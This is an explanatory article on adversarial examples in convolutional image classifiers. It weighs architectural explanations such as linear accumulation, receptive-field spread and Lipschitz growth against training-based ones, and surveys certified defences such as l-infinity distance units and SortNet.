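# How the architecture of convolutional networks contributes to adversarial vulnerability

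## Convolutional networks, adversarial perturbations and the architectural claim

Convolutional neural networks are machine-learning models that classify images and other data arranged in a grid. They pass an image through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of the previous layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network correctly labels a large collection of example images. A network can classify images very accurately and still change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Such an alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input, limited in size or extent, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. The altered image is an adversarial example.

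The problem first came up in computer security. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces its systematic study to Battista Biggio and colleagues, who evaded classifiers by searching for a small malicious change to the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training images. These networks all use weighted sums and learned from similar data, so either their structure or their training could explain the shared failures. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) favored the structural explanation. They argued that summation over many inputs is enough to cause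 the problem, and they showed how to make adversarial examples with a single quick calculation. In their best-known demonstration, no value in the image changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

Petersen and Zech (2025) define adversarial examples formally in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. An image x′ is an adversarial example to an image x, with perturbation δ, if x′ lies within distance δ of x, both images truly belong to the same class, and the classifier labels x correctly but x′ incorrectly. The same-class condition excludes changes that turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, because "dog" would then be the correct label.

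### One image through a small network

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The image is therefore 3,072 numbers, arranged in three grids called *channels*.

The first layer slides a *kernel* over the image. The kernel is a 3×3 grid of weights for each of the three channels, 27 weights in all. At each position, the network multiplies the 27 weights by the 27 image values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the *weighted sum*, and the part of the network that computes it at one position is a *unit*. The network then applies an activation function, usually the *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A kernel with positive weights on its left side and negative weights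 on its right gives large values wherever the image is brighter on the left, so it detects one kind of edge.

Applying the same kernel at every position produces a new 32×32 grid, provided the network pads the border of the image with zeros. This grid is one channel of the layer's output. A layer with 16 kernels has 16 output channels, so a 3×3 kernel in the next layer needs 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 weights. If that kernel moves two positions at a time (a *stride* of 2), its output grid shrinks to 16×16. A *pooling* layer shrinks the grid further by reducing each small block, say 2×2, to its maximum or mean. Many networks also have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Networks with this design are called residual networks, or ResNets. At the end, the network averages each channel over all positions and computes a weighted sum of those averages for each class. The ten results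 are the *class scores*, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

The architecture is everything in this description except the values of the weights and biases, which are set by training. It determines which numbers are added together, how large the kernels are and where the grid shrinks. It also determines each unit's *receptive field*, the set of input pixels that can influence the unit. The receptive field is 3×3 pixels in the first layer, 5×5 in the second and larger with each further layer.

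### Limits, attacks and scores

A *dense perturbation* changes most or all pixels slightly, while an *adversarial patch* changes one small region by any amount. A one-pixel attack is the extreme case of a patch. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, note that a network vulnerable to the usual dense attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

Researchers limit dense perturbations with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and a common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an image file. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The relative size of two perturbations can depend heavily on which norm is used. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, and turning a single black pixel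 white gives nearly the same, √3 or about 1.73. But the single-pixel change is about thirty times larger in the ℓ∞ norm.

The simplest dense attack is the *gradient-sign attack* of Goodfellow and colleagues. For each input value, it computes whether an increase would raise or lower the network's error, then moves the value by the full ℓ∞ limit in the direction that raises the error. *PGD* (projected gradient descent) takes many smaller gradient steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. *AutoAttack*, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings: two self-tuning versions of PGD and two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard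 of defended models, uses AutoAttack as its standard measure.

A defence can cause *gradient masking*, which makes gradients uninformative, so that attacks that follow gradients fail even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. The usual way to expose this is with an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that this has happened often, with many of the defences in papers at one leading 2018 conference proving inadequate soon after the conference announced its acceptances. *Adversarial training*, which trains the network on perturbed images generated against it as it learns, has held up better, though it offers no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried.

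*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the limit causes a misclassification. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack might cause more misclassifications, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Ordinary networks have nearly the widest possible gap between clean and robust accuracy. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a 20-layer ResNet that reached 92.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 0% under a self-tuning version of PGD with the 8/255 limit.

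### How margin and sensitivity give a safe radius

Whether a perturbation succeeds depends on how far it moves the class scores and how far they must move to change the prediction. The *margin* is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. The network's *Lipschitz constant*, L, is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, for a stated norm. If L is 2 in the ℓ2 norm, an input change of length 0.5 can move the vector of scores by at most 1.

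Suppose that such a network gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3, with all other classes lower. The margin is 2. A perturbation does most harm when it spends all its effect on these two scores, lowering one and raising the other equally. If the scores move by a total length of 1, "cat" can fall by at most 1/√2 and "dog" can rise by at most 1/√2, so the gap closes by at most √2, or about 1.41. The answer is still "cat". In general, as Tsuzuku and colleagues prove, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

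margin / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction. Here the safe radius is 2 / (1.414 × 2), or about 0.71. On the small photograph that covers every possible change of up to 3/255 per value, since the longest such change has a length of 0.65, but it does not cover 4/255. When the ℓ∞ norm measures both the input and the scores, a factor of 2 replaces the √2.

The guarantee ensures only that the network's prediction does not change within the radius, so if the prediction is wrong for the original image, it stays wrong. A large margin also means little by itself, because multiplying all the network's scores by ten also multiplies L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged.

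Computing L exactly is impractical for large networks, but an upper bound is easy to get by multiplying the constants of successive layers. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a skip connection, the constants of the two paths add, so if a block has constant 2 and its input is also added unchanged to its output, the bound is 3. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for the layers of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, and found them large. They also gave the caveat that matters most for the architectural explanation, which is that a large bound does not prove vulnerability, although a small one proves safety. The worst-case directions of different layers need not line up, so the product can be much larger than L. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that for one ordinary trained network, their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the true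 constant.

### The architectural claim and its rival

The claim that architecture makes convolutional networks vulnerable bundles together three statements, and any of them could be true without the others.

- **Accumulation.** A weighted sum adds up its inputs' changes, so many changes that are each negligible can produce a large one.
- **Spread.** Because receptive fields grow with depth, a change to a few pixels reaches more and more units.
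- **Growth.** Successive layers enlarge the change, until it outweighs the margin.

Coppola and Lee call the growth of a perturbation through the layers a "snowball effect" and treat it as a common intuition in the field. Vargas and Su come closest to observing it directly. They changed one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image and compared a ResNet's internal values before and after, layer by layer. In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and by the last layer strongly affected more than a quarter of the grid. But they also show a failed attack in which the difference spread in much the same way, while the network's confidence in the right answer fell only from 100% to 99%. Spread and growth are evidently not enough to change the answer, because the difference must also push the scores toward a wrong one.

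Which architectural properties matter depends on the type of perturbation. A dense perturbation changes every pixel, so its effect doesn't need to spread across the image. It relies on many small changes adding up within each layer's sums, and on the effect growing from layer to layer if the sums in the early layers are too small. A patch changes only a few pixels, so how far its effect spreads depends on the network's receptive fields. A patch can also work because one very large input can dominate a sum of many ordinary ones. *PatchGuard* (2020), a defence against patches, starts from these two properties, large receptive fields and linear aggregation. An architecture that resists patches may therefore do nothing against dense perturbations.

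Growth is also the least purely architectural of the three. Szegedy and colleagues point out that ReLU and max-pooling do not enlarge changes, so when a perturbation grows along a plain chain of layers, the growth must come from the weights, which the network learns in training.

The rival claim is that the fragile features come from training and data. On this view, a network learns whatever patterns predict the labels, including some that a tiny change can reverse, and the layers only compute what it has learned. An experiment by Coppola and Lee gives this claim some support. They ran a clean image and its adversarial version through the first layer of their ResNet, replaced a few channels of the clean result with the adversarial ones, and let the rest of the network continue. Replacing three particular channels out of 16 cut accuracy by 98 percentage points, while most other sets of three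 had marginal effects. The architecture treats all 16 channels alike, with the same kernel size and the same kind of sum, so the difference between them must be learned. However, the channels that did the damage also tended to have kernels with larger weights, which would make a sum amplify a change, so an explanation based on learned features and one based on amplification can describe the same fact.

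Distinguishing these claims requires experiments that vary one factor at a time. The clearest evidence for the role of architecture would be fragility in an untrained network, because no data has shaped its features. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves such fragility for convolutional networks with random weights and smooth activation functions, a class that excludes ReLU. Because an untrained network has not learned any correct answers, "adversarial" here means only that a small change to the input flips the output. Earlier proofs gave the same result for random networks without convolutions, which suggests that the fragility comes from layered sums in general rather than from convolution specifically.

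A second kind of evidence comes from changing the architecture while keeping the data and the training procedure fixed. *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (Gavrikov, 2023) reports that earlier studies of this sort found significant effects from downsampling, kernel size and the choice of activation function. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the altered network has to learn new weights, so a gain in robustness might come from the structure directly or from the different features that the structure led it to learn. Gradient masking can also make a network appear more robust when it isn't. *Beyond Weighted Summation* (2026) reports that units with learnable alternatives to the plain sum perform better on noisy images, but this doesn't establish adversarial robustness, because random noise seldom points in the direction an attacker would choose.

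Testing the training claim requires the reverse comparison, with the structure fixed and only the training changed. Goodfellow and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of images under the gradient-sign attack. After adversarial training, the same kind of network, still built from weighted sums, misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2%, so the improvement came from choosing the perturbations adversarially rather than from adding variety to the training images. The comparison is limited because the network had no convolutions, the adversarially trained version had more units per layer, and the attack was a single gradient step, much weaker than PGD or AutoAttack.

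## How a weighted sum adds up many small changes

Suppose that a unit has weights w₁, …, wₙ and an attacker adds δ₁, …, δₙ to its inputs. Its output before the activation function then changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each δ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. A term is largest when its δ has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight, and it then contributes ε times the absolute value of the weight. The attacker can do this for every term at once, so the worst case is

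ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the average absolute weight is m, the largest possible change in the sum is εmn. Doubling the number of inputs, n, doubles this change, although each input still changes by at most ε.

Deep inside a network, a unit with a 3×3 kernel over 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs. Suppose every weight is either +1/24 or −1/24, and an attacker changes each input by ε = 0.01. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the output moves by 576 × 0.01 / 24 = 0.24. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and the output typically moves by 0.01 × √576 / 24 = 0.01. Changing only one input by 0.01 moves the output by about 0.0004.

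The coordinated change has 24 times the effect of the random one, and 24 is the square root of the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a general version of this result for classifiers that consist of a single weighted sum of d inputs. Random noise typically has to be about √d times as long, in the ℓ2 norm, as the shortest perturbation that changes the answer. An attacker who is limited to a random subspace with only 1% of the d dimensions needs a perturbation about 10 times as long as the shortest one.

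### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on the εmn formula. An 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than one step of its scale, so a perturbation made entirely of such differences should not affect a classifier's output. But over enough inputs, these differences can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. They called this "accidental steganography" because the sum responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the rest of the image is much stronger.

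As long as no ReLU switches between zero and positive, all the layers of a deep network together compute one weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights are the network's gradient. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this sum has 3,072 terms, even though each first-layer unit may have only 27 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave nearly linearly because designers favour nearly linear units, which are easier to train.

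They offered several kinds of evidence:

- **A single sum can fail.** Logistic regression, which is one weighted sum followed by a squashing function, told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With ε = 0.25, the gradient-sign attack raised the error to 99%.
- **An attack that assumes linearity works on deep networks.** A convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, on images rescaled so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5.
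- **The errors fill wide regions.** As they moved one digit along the attack direction, the class scores of a deep network followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a broad range of ε.
- **Different models make the same mistakes.** When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

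They also tried one of several possible replacements for the weighted sum, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond to the distance between the input and a stored template. Under attack it still misclassified 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean images. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the RBF network was a weak classifier and the deeper versions that resisted attack were hard to train. The RBF network also agreed with the deep network's wrong class 54.3% of the time, so some of the agreement between models doesn't depend on a linear design.

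Another weakness of the results on digits is that the perturbations are visible. Their ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole brightness range, whereas invisible perturbations can fool networks on photographs.

### Whether the signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the εmn argument leaves out the image's own contribution to the sum, which grows with the number of inputs just as the perturbation's does. If the typical pixel and the typical weight stay the same, so does the ratio between the two contributions, and higher dimension does not make the model more vulnerable.

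We can see when this is right by comparing the 576-input unit with one that has four times as many inputs and weights of the same size. Suppose each input differs from its average by 0.1, up or down.

| What moves the output | 576 inputs | 2,304 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack of 0.01 per input, matched to the weights | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Image whose pattern matches the weights | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Image whose pattern is unrelated to the weights | about 0.1 | about 0.2 |

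When the image matches the weights, the attack is a tenth of the signal at both sizes, as Tanay and Griffin predict. When the image is unrelated to the weights, the terms of its weighted sum mostly cancel, so the attack is 2.4 times the signal in the small unit and 4.8 times in the large one, as the linear explanation predicts. Real images presumably fall in between. The effect of the number of inputs therefore depends on how well the weights match the pattern that distinguishes the classes.

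Tanay and Griffin backed their objection with two experiments. In the first, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), another single weighted sum, at each size. Misclassifying 99% of the digits required perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

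In the second, they invented two classes of 100×100 images. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one and white in the other. The SVM learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To move an image to the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also call the result halfway between the classes. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples, so linearity and high dimension are not sufficient to produce them.

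The data can also make fragility unavoidable for a linear classifier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a case in which the difference between the classes in each pixel shrinks as the number of pixels grows. No linear classifier that separates the classes perfectly can withstand, on average, a perturbation longer than half the distance between the two class averages. In this case, half the distance is 0.1, regardless of the number of pixels. With 2,500 pixels, the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as long.

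Enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels but hardly any new detail, so the first experiment doesn't show what happens with real high-resolution images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. The per-pixel distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. Dimension therefore does seem to matter for deep networks on photographs, but the paper leaves open whether the cause is the architecture or the way high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data. The researchers also found that each class occupies a rapidly shrinking share of the space of possible images as resolution rises. This undercuts several proofs that high dimension alone makes adversarial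 examples inevitable, because those proofs assume that classes are spread out.

### Tilted boundaries

If dimension and linearity aren't enough to put the decision boundary close to the images, there must be another cause. Tanay and Griffin proposed that training tilts the boundary.

Suppose the 576-input unit gives a positive output for "cat" and a negative one for "dog". Half of its inputs shift by 0.1 in the direction of their weights' signs for cats, and by 0.1 in the opposite direction for dogs. The other 288 have the same value in every image. A cat then scores 288 × 0.1 / 24 = 1.2, and the attack can't change the answer because it moves the score by at most 0.24. Multiplying the weights on the 288 constant inputs by ten, and adjusting the bias to compensate, leaves the score of every real image unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. But the attacker can also change the inputs that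 are constant in real images, and can now move the score by 0.01 × (12 + 120) = 1.32, which is enough to change the answer from "cat" to "dog".

Geometrically, the extra weight has tilted the boundary until it lies close to the data. The same can happen when the inputs vary slightly in the direction of the extra weight. Tanay and Griffin calculated a case in which the variance of the images is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle along the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images.

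Petersen and Zech prove a related result for the case where both the classifier and the correct rule are linear. A correctly classified image has an adversarial example if its distance to the true boundary is greater than its distance to the classifier's boundary times the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. This ignores the arbitrarily small extra distance needed to cross the classifier's boundary. A large angle makes the cosine small and the condition easy to meet. The perturbation still has to reach the classifier's boundary, so it is small only if that boundary is close to the image.

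In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, overfitting made the boundary tilt. They trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, and measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 5% of a right angle with the strongest penalty and 92% with the weakest. Faint, noisy-looking perturbations, much like those that fool deep networks, fooled the weakly regularised classifiers. All seven classifiers had the same architecture, a single weighted sum over the same 784 pixels, so the difference came from the training procedure alone.

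Whether this carries over to deep networks is less clear. Tanay and Griffin offered it as a hypothesis and admitted that they didn't know how to regularise a deep network effectively. Even for an SVM, the penalty stopped helping once they rescaled each pixel before training. Test error was only 1.2%, but the boundary tilted to 95% of a right angle. Goodfellow and colleagues had already raised a problem for any explanation based on overfitting. Networks trained on different images should overfit in different ways, yet they often make the same mistakes.

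Deep networks have room for tilting. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that real CIFAR-10 images of one class vary along only about 10 to 20 of 3,072 dimensions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class vary along about 3,060. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network confidently assigns to that class. Across 18 networks, the images assigned to a class varied along fewer dimensions in networks with higher robust accuracy. This correlation fits the tilting account but can't show which causes which.

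### How linear a trained network is

The linear explanation also assumes that a trained network behaves roughly like a single weighted sum within the range of changes an attack makes. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, using AlexNet and two deeper convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and VGG, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

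If a network were linear everywhere, its response to a perturbed photograph would equal its response to the photograph plus its response to the perturbation alone. In practice, the response to the perturbed photograph was unrelated to this sum. But this test is stricter than is necessary for the linear explanation, because a perturbation alone is far from any photograph. When Luo and colleagues instead added the perturbation to the photograph in increasing amounts, the score of the correct class at first changed almost linearly. The error of this local linear approximation was orders of magnitude smaller than the error of the sum.

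The damage also depended on where the perturbation was. The researchers computed a perturbation for the whole image, then kept only the part on the object or only the part on the background. The object part did almost as much damage as the whole perturbation, while the background part left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. The researchers concluded that these networks are locally linear in regions containing an object they recognise, and may be non-linear elsewhere. A plausible reason is that ReLU passes small changes through active units but blocks them in inactive ones.

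This led them to a simple countermeasure called foveation, which crops the image around the object and enlarges the crop. AlexNet put the correct label among its top five answers for 78.4% of clean images and 0.5% of attacked ones. Cropping raised the figure for attacked images to 78.0%. The network had learned to recognise objects at many positions and scales, but the perturbation worked only if each of its values was multiplied by the right weight. In the 576-input unit, cropping would be like shuffling the attacker's signs, which reduces the movement from 0.24 back towards 0.01.

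The near-complete recovery makes the method look better than it is, because these were the smallest perturbations that worked and any weakening could undo them. With perturbations of a fixed, barely visible size, cropping gained 30 to 40 points. After cropping, an attacker needed a perturbation roughly five to eight times as large. The attacker in these tests also prepared for at most one way of cropping and then faced another, whereas an adaptive attack would prepare for many crops at once.

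More recent evidence on linearity is mixed. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that chooses which wrong class to aim for by assuming that the network is almost linear at the scale of an adversarial perturbation. The attack outperformed AutoAttack on several defended networks and ran more than five times as fast, which suggests that the assumption is at least roughly right.

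Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, concluded that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false. They found a way to calculate exactly where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line. Between an image and its gradient-sign adversarial example, they found many pieces, usually more than in a random direction. Along the way, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. Their result also limits what Petersen and Zech's theorem for ReLU networks can explain, since that theorem constructs an adversarial example within the same linear piece as the original image.

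The two findings are at least partly compatible, because Luo and colleagues measured the score along the attack direction, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur compared entire gradients. Thousands of individual derivatives can fluctuate while their weighted total stays fairly steady, because the fluctuations tend to cancel, as random signs do in the 576-input unit. An attack only needs the total to keep the right sign.

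Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that robustly trained networks were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. This is in tension with the claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear, but it is consistent with the formula. The worst-case change in a linear function's output is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so a linear function can still be robust if its slope is small.

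### Failure without many small changes

The linear explanation relies on small changes adding up across many pixels, so it can't account for attacks that change only one. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel per image, with no limit on the size of the change, and fooled three convolutional networks on between 22.6% and 35.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images they tried.

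This kind of attack would have little effect on the 576-input unit. Moving one input from 0 to 1 changes its output by 1/24, or about 0.04. The coordinated attack changes the output six times as much by moving each input by only 0.01. A first-layer unit is more vulnerable, because a single pixel supplies three of its 27 inputs and can dominate the sum if the weights on those three are large.

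## Replacing the sum with medians, maxima and distances

A single pixel can dominate a weighted sum because the sum doesn't limit the influence of any one input. Other *aggregation rules*, or ways of combining many inputs into one value, do limit it. Statisticians compare these rules by their *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of inputs that an attacker must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far.

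Suppose nine inputs, already multiplied by their weights, are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The table shows the output of six rules when one of the 4s becomes 1,000, and when every value instead rises by 0.5. The trimmed mean here drops the smallest and largest values before averaging.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Original result | One value becomes 1,000 | Every value rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
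| Sum | 1/9 | 36 | 1,032 | 40.5 |
| Mean | 1/9 | 4 | 114.7 | 4.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2/9 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Median | 5/9 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Maximum | 1/9 | 6 | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| Second-largest | 2/9 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

A single corrupt value can change a sum or a mean by any amount, no matter how many other inputs there are. A trimmed mean that drops the k largest and k smallest values tolerates k corrupt ones. The median tolerates corruption in up to about half the values, and no rule can do much better, because beyond that point the corrupt values outnumber the genuine ones.

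The last column shows why a high breakdown point need not help against a dense perturbation. When every value rises by 0.5, the median and the mean both rise by 0.5. The same happens in the 576-input unit with weights of ±1/24. An attacker who moves every input by 0.01, with signs matched to the weights, raises each product by 0.01/24, so the median product also rises by 0.01/24. The median multiplied by 576, to put it on the scale of the sum, rises by 0.24, and so does the sum.

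The breakdown point is most informative when an attacker can add a few inputs of any size. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) studies such a case. Graph convolutional networks classify linked items, such as research papers that cite one another, by averaging the values of each item's neighbours. One false link adds one corrupt value to the average. Changing a single link was enough to alter the network's answer for about 80% of the items in one collection and 85% in another. Replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean made the networks much more robust. An adversarial patch on an image is a similar threat, which PatchGuard counters by masking suspiciously large features before adding up the rest.

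### What bounded sums cannot certify

Against dense perturbations, the mean is as good as the median. The mean is a weighted sum, and it is stable because the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. Any sum with that property moves by at most ε when each input moves by at most ε. If every unit in a network stays within this limit, and the activation functions do not enlarge changes, the whole network has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Half of an image's margin is then a certified radius. The absolute values of the 576-input unit's weights add up to 24, so dividing the weights by 24 would bring it within the limit.

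A network of bounded sums can't represent some very simple functions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, using inputs that are lists of d zeros and ones. The correct label is a *symmetric Boolean function*, a yes-or-no rule that depends only on how many ones the list contains. Examples are "at least one" (OR), "all" (AND) and "more than half" (majority). Two different lists differ by 1 in at least one position, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known list can have a certified ℓ∞ radius of 1/2. But for every symmetric rule, except those that always give the same answer, there is a dataset on which no network of bounded sums and elementwise activation functions can certify a radius above 1/(2d).

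A single unit that computes OR shows where this number comes from. The unit must give a low output for the list of all zeros and a high output for each of the d lists with a single 1. Changing the zero in position i to a 1 raises the output by the weight wᵢ. Since the absolute weights add up to at most 1, at least one of them is no larger than 1/d. For that position, the two outputs differ by at most 1/d, so wherever the threshold lies, one of them is within 1/(2d) of it. The best choice is to make every weight 1/d and put the threshold at 1/(2d). An attacker can then flip the answer for the list of all zeros by raising every input by just over 1/(2d), because the small changes add up.

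More layers don't help. When the input changes from all zeros to a list with a single 1, each input position changes by 1/d on average over the d such lists, because it is 1 in only one of them. Neither a bounded sum nor the activation function after it can increase this average change, so every unit at every depth, including the two class scores, changes by at most 1/d on average. The gap between the scores therefore changes by at most 2/d on average. If the smallest margin is m, the gap has to go from at least m in favour of "no" to at least m in favour of "yes" for every list with a single 1, a change of at least 2m. So m is at most 1/d, and the certified radius, m/2, is at most 1/(2d).

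With as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image has, 1/(2d) is about 0.00016, or one twenty-fourth of a single step on the 256-level scale.

On the same problem, the maximum is 0 for the list of all zeros and 1 for every other list, so with a threshold of 1/2 it tolerates any change smaller than 1/2 per input, however large d is. It achieves the best possible radius here despite having the worst possible breakdown point, because the two measures describe different attackers. An attacker who can turn one input from 0 to 1 can change the correct value of OR, so a good classifier should respond to that change.

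AND corresponds to the minimum in the same way, and majority to the median. All of these are *order statistics*, the k-th largest of a set of values for some k. Zhang and colleagues also proved that when the inputs range from 0 to 1, any network of bounded sums must differ from the correct order statistic by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on some input. Always answering 1/2 is off by at most 1/2, so for large d the network's worst-case error can be only slightly smaller than that of a constant.

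### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits what one kind of certificate can prove, and an ordinary network can be more robust than its certificate shows. Suppose a ReLU network has to find the larger of two pixel values, a and b. One unit passes a through, another computes b − a and keeps it if it is positive, and the output adds the two results. The output is exactly the maximum, which has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1. But the absolute values of the weights add up to 2 in b − a and 2 in the output, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 4, which certifies only a quarter of the true radius. Zhang and colleagues say their result would probably not apply to tighter ways of bounding the constant.

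Ordinary networks can also be robust without a certificate. The best CIFAR-10 model from RobustBench that *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) used for comparison was an adversarially trained network of ordinary weighted sums, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255.

The result also applies only to the ℓ∞ norm. For ℓ2 perturbations, weighted sums seem expressive enough, and some of the strongest certificates come from networks that use them.

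### Distance units and SortNet

The obvious response to the theorem is to put the maximum inside the units. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, had already done so, a year before the theorem explained why it might work. Their unit compares its inputs x₁, …, xₙ with a stored template w₁, …, wₙ and outputs the largest difference plus a bias:

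max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

If each input changes by at most ε, each difference between an input and its template value changes by at most ε, and so does the largest difference. Stacking these units therefore never enlarges a change, whatever the depth or the template values. Half the margin is again a certified radius, and computing it takes a single run of the network. A layer of units that measure ℓ2 distance can enlarge a change.

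The unit can also compute a plain maximum. With inputs between 0 and 1, a template of −1 in every position and a bias of −1, it outputs max(xᵢ + 1) − 1, which is the largest input. Two layers of distance units can represent any Boolean function and any order statistic. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that two layers are also enough to classify a whole training set with perfect certified accuracy, if images of different classes are far enough apart. CIFAR-10 meets this condition for radii up to 0.106, more than three times the usual 8/255. The network in the proof has one hidden unit per training image and finds the nearest one, so the theorem doesn't cover accuracy on new images.

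Finding a good network by training is harder. A maximum depends on only one input at a time, so the gradient reaches only one template value per unit. The researchers therefore trained with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm, and raised p from 8 to about 1,000 as training went on. The guarantee was weaker while p was small. With p = 8, the Lipschitz bound of their six-layer network was roughly 600 instead of 1, so a large margin during training meant little. Only 1.62% of the training images ended up with the intended margin. With the same architecture, a new loss function that ignores the Lipschitz constant early on and concentrates on certified margins later raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%.

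*SortNet*, which Zhang and colleagues designed in light of their theorem, uses all the order statistics. Each unit adds a bias to every input, takes absolute values and sorts the results from largest to smallest. It then takes a weighted sum of them, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Each weight therefore applies to a rank, such as "third-largest", rather than to a position in the image. Putting all the weight on the first rank reproduces the distance unit.

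Sorting thousands of values in every unit is slow, so the practical version fixes the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Training can then avoid sorting by dropping each input at random with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest. The k-th largest value is the maximum only if it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are dropped, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹. On average, the random maximum therefore equals the weighted sum.

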